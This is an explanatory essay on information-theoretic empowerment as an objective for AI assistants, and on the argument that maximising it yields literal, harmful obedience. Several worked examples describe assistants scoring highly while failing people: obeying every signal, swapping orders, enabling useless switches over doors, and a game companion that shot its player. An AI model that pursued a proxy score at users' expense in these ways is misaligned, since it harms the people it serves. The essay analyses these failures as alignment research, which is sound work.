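# Maximising human empowerment and the problem of literal obedience in AI assistants

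## Empowerment as a measure of control, and how an assistant enters it

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a drive that any organism or robot could have, whatever its task. Others have since proposed AI assistants that maximise the empowerment of the person they serve, without guessing what that person wants. If the assistant's score depends on how much the person's actions change the world, the assistant may score higher by responding to everything the person does. It could then act like the genie of folklore, who grants careless and harmful wishes exactly as worded. Whether this follows depends on details of the definition, which can be illustrated with a very small machine.

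### Four buttons

Someone presses one of four buttons out of your sight, and you see only which of four lamps comes on. How much have you learned about which button they pressed? *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which is about sending messages over noisy lines, founded the theory that answers such questions.

The theory starts from entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a result before you see it. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible results, and with k equally likely results it comes to log₂ k bits. Mutual information is how many bits observing one variable tells you, on average, about another. With X for the button and Y for the lamp,

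I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

that is, the uncertainty about the lamp minus whatever uncertainty remains once you know the button. The number is the same in the other direction: the lamp tells you as much about the button as the button does about the lamp.

Suppose each of the four buttons lights its own lamp. If all four are equally likely to be pressed, H(Y) is 2 bits. Knowing which button was pressed leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. But this figure depends on how the person chooses buttons as well as on the panel. If they always press the first button, the same lamp lights every time and the mutual information drops to 0, although the wiring has not changed. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input, so it depends only on the panel, and here it is 2 bits.

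If two of the four buttons light the same lamp, pressing all four equally often gives only 1.5 bits, because the shared lamp comes on half the time. Pressing those two less often, so that each of the three lamps comes on a third of the time, gives the maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The fourth button therefore adds nothing to the capacity. If every button instead lights a lamp at random, the lamps still vary, but knowing which button was pressed doesn't help you predict which lamp comes on, so the capacity is 0.

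Partial noise gives a capacity in between. Suppose each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten and otherwise lights one of the other three at random. The capacity is then 1.37 bits, less than three perfectly reliable outcomes would give. By this measure, having many possible outcomes adds little empowerment if a person cannot reliably choose among them.

### From the panel to an agent

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a panel of this sort. The agent's actions are the input, and what it senses some steps later is the output. For n actions beginning at time t, and the sensor reading S at time t + n,

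empowerment = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the action sequence. The number n is the horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the calculation looks. Empowerment is 0 when nothing the agent does makes a difference to what it senses.

When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor readings the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*. For example, an agent on a square grid might be able to step in four directions or stay put. In five steps, with no wall nearby, it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. From a corner, it can reach only 21 cells, or 4.39 bits.

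Whether two actions have different results depends on what is measured. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if only the visible page is measured, but different if the feel of the moving hand is included. The 2005 definition uses the agent's own senses. Later work mostly uses the state of the world instead, or, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), only the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control. Someone has to choose what to measure, and that choice can change the empowerment score a good deal.

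Designers used utility functions, scores that tell an adaptive system which situations to prefer, but had to build and adjust a new one for each task. The inventors of empowerment therefore wanted a measure that didn't include a goal. More sugar around a bacterium, a higher rank for a chimpanzee in its group and more money in a person's bank account all seemed to provide more options. Players of the board game Othello had already learned that, other things being equal, the side with more available moves is better off. Salge and colleagues illustrated the intuition with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without working through the possible courses of their lives. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this kind of preparedness.

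Empowerment has to vary with circumstances to guide behaviour. The same actions can have different effects in different states of the world, so Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, distinguish general empowerment from empowerment computed separately for each state. An agent that maximises empowerment compares the states it could move to and moves towards those where its empowerment is higher.

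### Influence that a person has but does not use

The action distribution that attains the maximum is used only to compute a state's score, and the agent then chooses its actions in some other way. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. An agent might prefer to stand where it could jump off, because the option to jump adds to the outcomes it can reach. It would not jump if it expected to break in the fall or face a difficult climb back, since either would leave it with less influence. If its footing is unreliable, it keeps slightly away from the edge because it might fall.

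In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. For a person, the calculation leaves out habits, intentions and good sense. Someone at the working panel has 2 bits of empowerment even if they sit with folded arms or would never press the fourth button.

### The assistant inside the channel

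Suppose an assistant sits between the buttons and the lamps. It sees which button the person presses and decides which lamp to light. If only the lamp counts as the result, the person's empowerment depends on the assistant. An assistant that always lights the first lamp, or picks lamps at random, leaves the person with 0 bits. One that reserves a different lamp for each button gives the full 2 bits.

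This is human empowerment: the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states, with the assistant's behaviour counted as part of the channel. Salge and Polani used it in a proposal for generic rules of robot conduct, treating the robot as part of the outside world through which the person's actions take effect. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write the channel out explicitly. Let P(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ) be the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the person does aₕ and the assistant does aᵣ, and let π(aᵣ | s) be the assistant's policy, the probability that it does aᵣ in state s. The channel that the person faces is then

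p(s′ | s, aₕ) = Σ π(aᵣ | s) · P(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ),

summed over the assistant's possible actions. Change π and the channel changes with it, even if the person and the physical world stay exactly as they were.

An assistant that chooses its behaviour to maximise human empowerment is a capacity maximiser. Calculating empowerment involves a hypothetical maximisation over everything the person could do, likely or not. The assistant then actually adopts the behaviour that makes empowerment highest, and this behaviour determines the effects of the person's actions.

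In this formula, the assistant chooses its action based on the state before the person's latest move, so it reacts to a button press one step later. A calculation with a one-step horizon would miss that reaction.

### Versions of the definition

Authors who write "empowerment" do not all compute the same thing, and some of the differences bear directly on how an assistant would behave.

The 2005 definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without responding to what happens. A closed-loop version lets each action depend on what has happened so far. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces that version to work by Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced ordinary mutual information with directed information, a related measure that handles influence in both directions between agent and world. Feedback makes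 no difference in a fully predictable world, because the agent could have foreseen everything it observes.

The gap between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment can be large in a noisy world. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a grid with a safe corridor and an open square laid out like a chessboard. Half of the square's cells allowed only left and right moves, and the other half allowed only up and down. A wrong move sent the agent to a corner from which it rarely escaped. Valid moves also sometimes failed, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Open-loop empowerment in the square was very small and fell as the sequences grew longer, so this measure favoured the corridor. An agent that watched where it was could cross the square safely. People watch what they are doing, so the closed-loop version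 is more natural for human empowerment, though it is harder to compute.

Definitions also differ in whether the output is the final state or the whole trajectory, meaning every state along the way. Klyubin and colleagues allowed for both. On the open grid, five steps lead to 61 possible end cells but 3,125 different paths, so using the whole trajectory raises the score from 5.93 bits to 11.61. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues combine feedback with whole trajectories, which gives a figure at least as high as the 2005 form. With an assistant involved, the choice of output can also change how much the score depends on the assistant. If the state just after a press records which button was pressed, the trajectory already carries 2 bits about the press before the assistant acts, and lighting the matching lamp adds none. If only the final lamp counts, both bits depend on the assistant.

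The last difference is whether to maximise over the person's actions at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops that step and defines effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the person's actual or modelled behaviour. In that paper the objective is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ the current state and s⁺ a state drawn at random from the future. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. It also governs the random draw, which at γ = 0.9 lands about ten steps ahead on average.

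The reason for the change was practical, since a learning system has samples of what people do but not of everything they might do. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to language models that help programmers, also notes that it is hard to optimise over whole action sequences and to compute mutual information over long horizons.

Effective empowerment can never exceed the capacity of the same channel, because capacity is the maximum over all possible patterns of behaviour, including the person's actual one. But effective empowerment can be much lower. If a person presses the first button nine times in ten and divides the remaining presses equally among the other three, the mutual information on the perfect panel is 0.63 bits, against a capacity of 2. An assistant scored on effective empowerment gains little by attending to the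 buttons this person rarely uses, while one that maximises capacity gives them full weight. A conclusion about one kind of assistant therefore needs a separate argument before it can be applied to the other.

### Why designers of assistants took it up

Helpful machines are usually built to work out what a person wants and help bring it about. Researchers often formalise this as an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows, and the machine must learn it from the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that this requires a true utility function to exist and to be identifiable. They doubt both, citing work that finds human goals changeable and impossible to pin down from behaviour. People also act against their stated aims, or do not know what their aims are. A machine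 that optimises a slightly wrong guess can do direct harm.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer the person's goal and guesses B, the person is stuck. A robot that instead acts to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C, without needing to know that the person wants C. It leaves A and D closed because A is too small for the person to get through and D leads to the same place as C. If staying put counts as an outcome, the person now has three distinct outcomes, or 1.58 bits, the same as on the panel with the redundant button.

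Salge and Polani also favoured empowerment because it doesn't depend on language. Rules such as "do no harm" presuppose a machine that knows what harm is, and lawyers still argue over the word. Empowerment avoids this problem because it is computed from actions and their effects. Ellis and colleagues add that an assistant could always ask what the user intends, but that the questions interrupt the work. The 2024 paper on effective empowerment assumes much less, requiring only that the assistant can tell which actions are the person's.

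Some theory also suggests that empowering people helps them get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, for a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of a person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person pursues rewards more or less rationally, that every state is reachable and that the possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, but real people care intensely about a few outcomes and not at all about most.

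Heitzig and Potham also want to avoid guessing at goals, but they think the capacity measure goes too far in leaving goals out, because it has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain anything. A panel that works four decorative lamps scores 2 bits, the same as one whose buttons lock the door, unlock it, call a doctor and put out a fire.

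## The argument that maximising human empowerment produces an assistant that obeys every signal

Some advocates see it as an advantage that empowerment leaves out what a person wants. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that a safe AI can do without a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". The objection is that such an AI would do whatever anyone's behaviour happened to trigger.

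The objection starts from signals. A signal is anything a person does that the assistant can detect and react to, whether or not they meant it as an instruction. A typed request is a signal, and so is a cough. The argument then has six premises:

1. The assistant's reactions are part of the channel from the person to the world.
2. The capacity of that channel rises when different signals reliably get different results.
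3. Refusing, reinterpreting or ignoring signals merges results that could have stayed separate, and this costs bits.
4. A capacity maximiser therefore reacts to every signal.
5. An assistant that reacts to every signal is literally obedient: it carries out what an instruction says, without checking it against what the person intends or whether it is harmful.
6. Literal obedience is dangerous.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of human empowerment, provided the calculation leaves time for the assistant to react before measuring the result. Premises 2 and 3 follow from the mathematics of mutual information, with some conditions. Later sections test premises 4, 5 and 6.

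Heitzig and Potham come closest to stating the argument in print. They expect a capacity-maximising robot to offer people as many options as possible and to ignore social norms. It would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because the capacity calculation does not account for human mistakes. They add that the robot would obey right away if the calculation also discounted later influence. They make these points in passing, to contrast with their own proposal, which is the subject of their theorems.

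### What the mathematics rewards

Let A be the signals a person sends and S the state of the world some time later. The formula for the panel of buttons then becomes

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

The first term rewards varied results, and the second penalises unpredictable ones. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same split for a single learning agent, and points out that the first term can be high even if the agent stays in a small area, as long as that area has many states to switch between. Likewise, an assistant's responses to signals can be minor, as long as it responds differently to each one.

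If the assistant gives every signal one fixed result, the second term is zero, and the capacity is log₂ k for k distinct results. The number of signals sets a ceiling on this, because mutual information also equals H(A) − H(A | S) and so cannot exceed H(A). A person with |Aₕ| possible signals at each of T steps can send |Aₕ|ᵀ different sequences, and therefore

human empowerment ≤ T log₂ |Aₕ|.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give this bound for the closed-loop version, in which the person can respond to events along the way. With four signals and three steps, the bound is 6 bits. The assistant reaches it only in the extreme case of premise 2, where each of the 64 possible signal sequences leads to a different result, so anyone who saw the result could work out exactly which signals the person had sent.

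*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes the same idea geometrically. Each action open to the person has its own probability distribution over future states, and the person's influence grows as these distributions move apart. An assistant can sometimes separate them by changing the surroundings, such as by moving an obstacle out of the person's way. It has fewer options when the person's actions are words. Saying "left" or "right" in an empty room changes almost nothing, so the two words have different results only if something reacts to them differently. Premise 2 therefore applies most strongly to assistants that people talk to.

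Premise 3 concerns the reverse, merging two results into one. This can never raise the mutual information, because someone who sees the merged result knows no more about the signal than before. When every signal has a fixed result, going from k results to k − 1 lowers the capacity by log₂(k / (k − 1)). Going from two results to one lowers it by a whole bit, but going from 100 to 99 lowers it by only about 0.014 bits. A pure maximiser would avoid even that small loss, because it has no other goal to weigh against it. If capacity were one consideration among several, the others could easily outweigh the loss.

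An intent filter is any process that lets an assistant reinterpret, question or refuse an instruction because of its likely purpose or effect. Such filters reduce capacity, measured in bits, in different ways. Suppose a person can give one of four orders or say nothing, and each choice has its own result. The five possible results give a capacity of 2.32 bits. If the assistant silently refuses one of the orders, that order has the same result as saying nothing, which leaves four results and a capacity of 2 bits.

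Questions reduce capacity because they use up time. A person who can give four different orders can send 16 sequences in two steps. If the assistant acts on each order at once and the results last, the capacity is 4 bits. An assistant that acts only when it hears the same order twice can produce only five results, one for each order and one where it does nothing, so the capacity falls to 2.32 bits.

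Unpredictable second-guessing also reduces the capacity. With two possible orders, an assistant that does the opposite at random one time in ten cuts it from 1 bit to 0.53. A filter that follows a fixed rule avoids this loss, even if it treats the same order differently at night and by day, because the capacity is calculated from the current state, which includes the time of day.

Premise 3 is too strong for one kind of refusal. If the assistant answers each forbidden order with a different explanation, and the measured state includes those explanations, the refused orders remain as distinct as if the assistant had carried them out, so refusing does not lower the empowerment score. A refusal lowers the score only when it leaves the measured state as some other signal would have left it. Whoever chooses what to measure therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which refusals lower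 the score.

### Eight wordings and four intentions

In a simple hypothetical case, people ask a household assistant to warm the room, cool it, open the blinds or close them. Each of these four requests has two common wordings, such as "turn the heating on" and "it's freezing in here". Saying nothing is not an option in this example, and only the final state of the room matters.

An assistant that follows the intention gives four results, so the person has 2 bits of empowerment. Another assistant responds differently to every wording. It heats the room to 20 degrees for "turn the heating on" and to 25 for "it's freezing in here", and does something similar with the other pairs. It gives eight results, so the person has 3 bits. With either assistant, the state of the room shows which of the four things the person wanted, which accounts for 2 bits. The third bit comes only from which phrase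 they used.

| How the assistant treats the eight wordings | Distinct results | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A separate result for each | 8 | 3 bits |
| Separate results, but it refuses both wordings of one request | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| One result for each intention | 4 | 2 bits |
| One result for each intention, but it refuses two of the four | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| No response to anything | 1 | 0 bits |

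Here "nothing happens" counts as a single result shared by all refused requests. Refusing both wordings of one request lowers the literal-minded assistant's score by 0.19 bits, while recognising that pairs of wordings mean the same thing lowers it by a full bit. In this example, at least, the measure penalises understanding people more than refusing them, so an assistant that never cools the room but responds differently to each of the other phrases scores higher than one that gets all four requests right.

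The extra bit is available only if the room has more possible results than following the intention uses. If the heating has a single setting and the blinds are either open or shut, there may be only four results, and following the intention ties for the highest possible score. Real surroundings are rarely so limited, because a difference of one degree or a delay of one minute is a separate result if the measurement is fine enough to register it.

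Effective empowerment is calculated from the person's actual behaviour, so the literal-minded assistant's advantage depends on how the person talks. If the four intentions are equally common and the person always uses the same phrase for the same request, both assistants score 2 bits. If the person uses the less common phrase for each request one time in ten, the literal-minded assistant scores 2.47 bits and the other still scores 2. Their capacities stay at 3 and 2 bits however the person talks.

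### Whose actions count as the input

All of these figures treat the person's actions as the only input. People also speak of the "joint empowerment" of a person and an AI, and this can mean either of two quantities:

human empowerment = max I(Aₕ; S), over the person's actions, with the AI's policy inside the channel;

team capacity = max I(Aₕ, Aᵣ; S), over the actions of the person and the AI together.

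Suppose an AI has eight actions, each with a different result, and a person has four buttons that can affect the outcome only through the AI. If the AI ignores the buttons, human empowerment is 0 bits and team capacity is 3 bits. If the AI responds to each button with a different action, human empowerment rises to 2 bits and team capacity stays at 3. Team capacity is calculated over everything the AI could do, so it doesn't depend on how the AI actually chooses. Only human empowerment rewards responsiveness, and the six premises apply only to an AI that maximises human empowerment.

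Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) call the second quantity "joint empowerment" in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. They were concerned that AI agents trained together come to expect particular behaviour from their partners and fail when a partner does something else. They first proposed rewarding the potential influence of one agent's action on another agent's next action, which directly favours reacting. That requires a separate calculation for every pair of agents, so they offered joint empowerment as a substitute that needs less computation and treats the whole group as a single organism.

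They expected both rewards to make agents responsive to one another, but the eight-action AI shows that the joint score can be high even when agents are not. They also acknowledged that empowerment ignores what a reaction is like and whether it is good. This mattered less in their system because the agents were also rewarded for the task itself, which could favour useful reactions over useless ones. A capacity maximiser has no such task reward.

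Describing a person and a machine as one system does not settle whose empowerment is being measured. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, describe a machine as an extension of its user's capacity to act, and trust as a sense of virtual control over it. Control still starts with the person, as in human empowerment. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* mostly proposes maximising the empowerment of others, which is also human empowerment, but it treats organisations as agents too, and suggests that agents with the same goals and world model could merge into a group with a higher empowerment score. If a person belonged to such a group, the group's score could rise while that person's own influence disappeared.

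An empowerment calculation can also leave out the assistant's reactions by treating its actions as noise instead of adding them to the input. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions this way in each agent's channel to its own future state. The paper's "altruistic" agent maximises another agent's empowerment. Because the altruistic agent's actions count as noise rather than as replies, it can improve its partner's situation but gets no credit for doing what its partner signals, so Premise 1 fails in this kind of model.

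### Asimov's laws restated as empowerment

Salge and Polani had described responsiveness as a benefit in a robot several years earlier. They started from the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which they thought captured the safety, compliance and robustness that people want from any tool. They then looked for a counterpart to each law that a robot could compute.

| Asimov's law | Counterpart | From | To |
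|---|---|---|---|
| First: do not injure people or let them come to harm | Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's senses |
| Second: obey orders, unless this breaks the First Law | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's sensors |
| Third: protect yourself, unless this breaks the First or Second Law | Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's sensors |

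Robot empowerment keeps the robot away from situations where it would break down or get stuck. It can also keep the robot away from people, since an unpredictable person makes the results of the robot's actions harder to foresee.

In one simulation of human empowerment, a laser beam blocked a person's way but did not affect the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let them pass. The robot had an incentive to do this only when the person was close enough to the beam to use the gap. Standing right next to the person lowered their empowerment, because the robot was then in their way. When the robot was far away, its position did not affect the person's empowerment, so it would have had no incentive to return.

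Transfer empowerment was their remedy for a robot that drifts away. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it, which need not mean physically close. The person can affect the robot directly. In one simulation, the robot shut down if anyone came too near, so a person could stop it by walking towards it, and transfer empowerment was higher in a ring around them. The person can also affect the robot through its own behaviour, when it notices what they do and reacts. In another simulation, the robot mirrored the person's movements whenever it could see them, so transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view and was not so close that it shut down.

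Salge and Polani preferred to reward the person's influence on the robot rather than the reverse. They noted that control over something like the robot's position is limited, so any control the person gains is lost to the robot. Rewarding the robot's influence on the person would have given the robot a reason to take control away from the person.

Salge and Polani then wrote that, for the calculation, "it does not matter how precisely robot actions are matched to human actions". The robot needs to respond in the same way each time, because this extends the person's influence on the world. People could learn the pattern and use their movements as "proto-gestures" to direct the robot. Salge and Polani conceded that this is far from giving spoken orders, but thought people could in time learn a whole command language of gestures and behaviours.

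This is a practical example of premise 2, and it shows that a signal can bear little resemblance to an order. Someone who walks to the window for fresh air moves the mirroring robot just as someone who means to steer it does. Other things being equal, a robot that always moved the opposite way would score just as well, so a consistent response may not be the one a person expects.

The robot has an incentive to comply even without a separate term for transfer empowerment. When human empowerment measures the person's influence on the state of the world, it already includes any influence they have through the robot. Salge and Polani observed that human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be the same quantity if the person and the robot could both sense everything. They kept the two apart by giving the person and the robot different sensors.

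Asimov's Second Law makes an exception for harmful orders, but transfer empowerment does not, so any restraint has to come from how a designer combines the three quantities. Salge and Polani rejected a strict ranking with human empowerment first, because a robot could nearly always find some small gain in it to pursue, and the other two would never affect its behaviour. They discussed a weighted sum instead, and expected one bit of human empowerment to deserve more weight than one bit of transfer empowerment. They also conjectured that, with a long enough horizon, maximising human empowerment might produce compliance and self-preservation by itself. This conjecture does not settle whether a long horizon would also give a robot reason to refuse irreversible orders.

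Their evidence for compliance is limited. The mirroring rule was built into the simulation, so the result shows that a mirroring robot scores well but not whether a maximiser would discover mirroring. They also pointed out that their open-loop calculation, which fixes action sequences in advance, cannot properly represent agents that react to each other within the horizon. They did not offer the three quantities as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treated safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main job. The objection to capacity maximisers concerns a more ambitious design, in which human empowerment is the only objective.

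### Coupled empowerment in game companions

A related design had already controlled characters in a computer game. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion for the player of a simple dungeon game, in which characters take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion looked two turns ahead and chose the action with the highest expected value of

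0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment.

They found the weights by experiment. Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion's actions can affect the player's sensors. It therefore rewards the companion for being where it can affect the player, not for responding to the player's signals.

The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, kept out of the player's way and followed the player through a narrow corridor that it would otherwise have avoided. When enemies threatened both characters, it saved itself first if the player could survive a hit, but sacrificed itself if the player had only one health point left. It helped in these ways without a model of the player's goals. But the player never gave it an order, so the tests provide little evidence about obedience.

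Faults in the early versions are more relevant to the argument. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalled that a player with ten health points could lose eight or nine before the companion reacted. Sometimes the companion shot the player. Injured characters could do as much as healthy ones until they died, so with the short lookahead, lost points did not affect the empowerment score. The designers fixed this by making an injured character's actions fail more often, so that every lost point reduced its empowerment.

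The companion also treated the player as a threat, because its model assumed that the player acted at random and might shoot it at any moment. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" correction, which removed from its predictions any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. The correction changed only the companion's forecast of the player's next move. The empowerment calculation still counted every action the player could take, however unlikely or unwise.

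## Responding to signals is weaker than obeying instructions

An assistant can react reliably to every signal and still do the wrong thing, but Premise 5 treats any assistant that reacts to every signal as one that carries out orders. If a household assistant always brings tea when someone asks for coffee, and coffee when they ask for tea, the two orders still lead to two distinct results. The person therefore has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as with an assistant that gets both orders right.

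The formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, not which order belongs with which drink, so swapping the drinks leaves the total unchanged. This property is called relabelling invariance. There are 24 one-to-one ways to match four orders with four drinks. All 24 give 2 bits of mutual information, but only one is right, and nine get every order wrong. A capacity maximiser that chose among them at random would get one order right on average, and the average would be the same for any number of orders.

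An assistant that never does what the person asks can score higher on empowerment than one that sometimes does. An assistant that ignores the order and picks one of the four drinks at random gives the person 0 bits of empowerment, but it brings the right drink a quarter of the time. An assistant that picks at random among the three drinks the person didn't order gives them 0.42 bits, but it never brings the right one. Its score is higher because each drink it brings rules out one of the four possible orders.

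Shannon deliberately left out meaning, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of transmitting messages. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, separated that problem from two others, which are whether the symbols convey the intended meaning and whether the meaning leads the receiver to act as the sender wished. He added that any limit on transmitting the symbols also limits the other two. Obedience therefore requires capacity, since an assistant cannot carry out four different orders if the person has only 1 bit of empowerment, but capacity doesn't guarantee obedience. A telephone company can harmlessly scramble a call if it unscrambles it at the far end, but a person who orders coffee and gets tea can't turn the tea into coffee.

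### From reaching goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how influence and success are related. In their model, a person has one of N equally likely goals, and the assistant doesn't know which. No course of events satisfies two goals at once. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory, or how many bits an onlooker who saw every state would learn about what the person was pursuing. With G for the goal, ξ for the trajectory and A for the person's actions, the theorem is

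B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ human empowerment.

Human empowerment here is the closed-loop version, a capacity measured over the whole trajectory. Realised influence, I(A → ξ), is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory when they behave as they actually do. Like effective empowerment, it can't exceed that capacity.

Goal revelation, I(G; ξ), can't exceed realised influence, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. It can be lower if some of those actions are unrelated to the goal. For example, someone who wants coffee might pick a cup at random. If the assistant uses that cup, the choice adds to the person's realised influence, but an onlooker can't learn from it which drink they wanted.

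B is a minimum for goal revelation, calculated from how often people would reach their goals. Suppose the onlooker always guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually get what they want, this guess is usually right, so the trajectory must contain information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates wrong guesses to remaining uncertainty, turns this into a number. In the simplest version, with c for the average chance of reaching the goal,

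B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability c. If c is no better than guessing, B is 0.

A high rate of success therefore guarantees some goal revelation, and with it some influence. Premise 5 needs a guarantee in the other direction, from influence to success, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed that none exists. In their smallest example, a person has two possible goals. Nine times in ten, the interface delivers the goal the person pursues. Otherwise, it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal from a success and nothing from a failure, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. They then swapped the two results.

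| Interface | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal pursued | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Results swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

The 0.9 bits in this table measure goal revelation, not empowerment. However, if the person has only these two actions, empowerment is also 0.9 bits with either interface. The zero in the table assumes that the person keeps asking for coffee when they want coffee, but someone who noticed the swap could ask for tea instead.

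The general result, Proposition 3, covers any number of goals and any rearrangement of the results. If pursuing one goal never achieves another by accident, a rearrangement that moves every result reduces the chance of success for every goal to zero and leaves goal revelation unchanged. So no measure that is unaffected by such rearrangements can guarantee that people get what they want. Adding a more sophisticated information measure of the same kind to the assistant's objective would not help.

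A high empowerment score can also come from influence that nobody has a use for. Proposition 2 describes a person who wants to enter one of four rooms in a building that also has seven switches, which affect nothing the person wants. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or none at each of three steps, which gives 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps or stay outside, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A capacity maximiser therefore enables the switches and leaves the person unable to enter any room. The gap in scores grows without limit as the numbers of switches and steps increase. The problem arises only when the robot has to choose, because enabling both would score higher still.

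Examples built to separate two measures don't show how often they disagree in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, not half the time as their comparison to a coin flip implies. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

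As they point out, the simulation favoured agreement, because every outcome could be someone's goal and no results were swapped. The simulated person also always took the action most likely to reach their goal. A person who knows the assistant's responses that well could compensate for any swap, so the simulation gives little evidence about people who expect words to have their usual meanings.

### An interface trained on information alone

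Engineers face the same problem when they design controls for people who can't use a keyboard or joystick. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) tried to train an interface to interpret a user's commands without labelled examples, feedback or any knowledge of the task. They compared this to receiving messages from aliens whose language and aims are unknown.

They did not think maximising the user's influence would be enough. If someone shuffles the letters on a keyboard, each key still types its own character, so the text contains as much information about the key presses as before. But the keyboard is much harder to use.

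Their remedy relied on how people behave. They assumed that commands become more erratic when an interface is unintuitive, because people get confused or try things to see what happens. They therefore added a second term, the information that the current state gives about the command, which falls when people respond erratically to the same situation. With x for the command, s for the state before it and s′ for the state after it, the terms add up to

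I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

The H(x) in this total is higher when people use a wide range of commands, so an interface can't score well by frustrating people until they send the same command every time.

The total also reveals a weakness in the remedy. On a keyboard where each key types its own character, the change in the text always shows which key the person pressed, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and the score is just H(x), whatever the layout. Someone who hits the 26 letter keys at random therefore scores 4.70 bits, the maximum, while someone typing English scores less because some letters are more common than others.

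The added term only cancels what confusion adds to the other term. Effective empowerment doesn't include the added term, so confusion can raise it. The person who presses the first of four buttons nine times in ten has 0.63 bits of effective empowerment. If someone rewires the panel and the confused person tries all four buttons equally often, their effective empowerment rises to 2 bits.

The remedy can therefore work only when the change in state doesn't fully reveal the command. Reddy and colleagues first tested their score on data from four earlier projects, with about 540,000 examples of people typing by eye gaze, controlling a simulated robot arm and playing the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. The score predicted people's performance in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In every task, people performed best with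 the highest-scoring interface, although each task had few interfaces to compare.

One set of Lunar Lander data at first gave a strong negative correlation. An assistant in that study prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands had little effect on the next state. Reddy and colleagues got a positive correlation when they instead measured the state at the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later. The designer therefore has to know how soon the user wants a command to take effect, which they considered the main limit on how generally their method applies.

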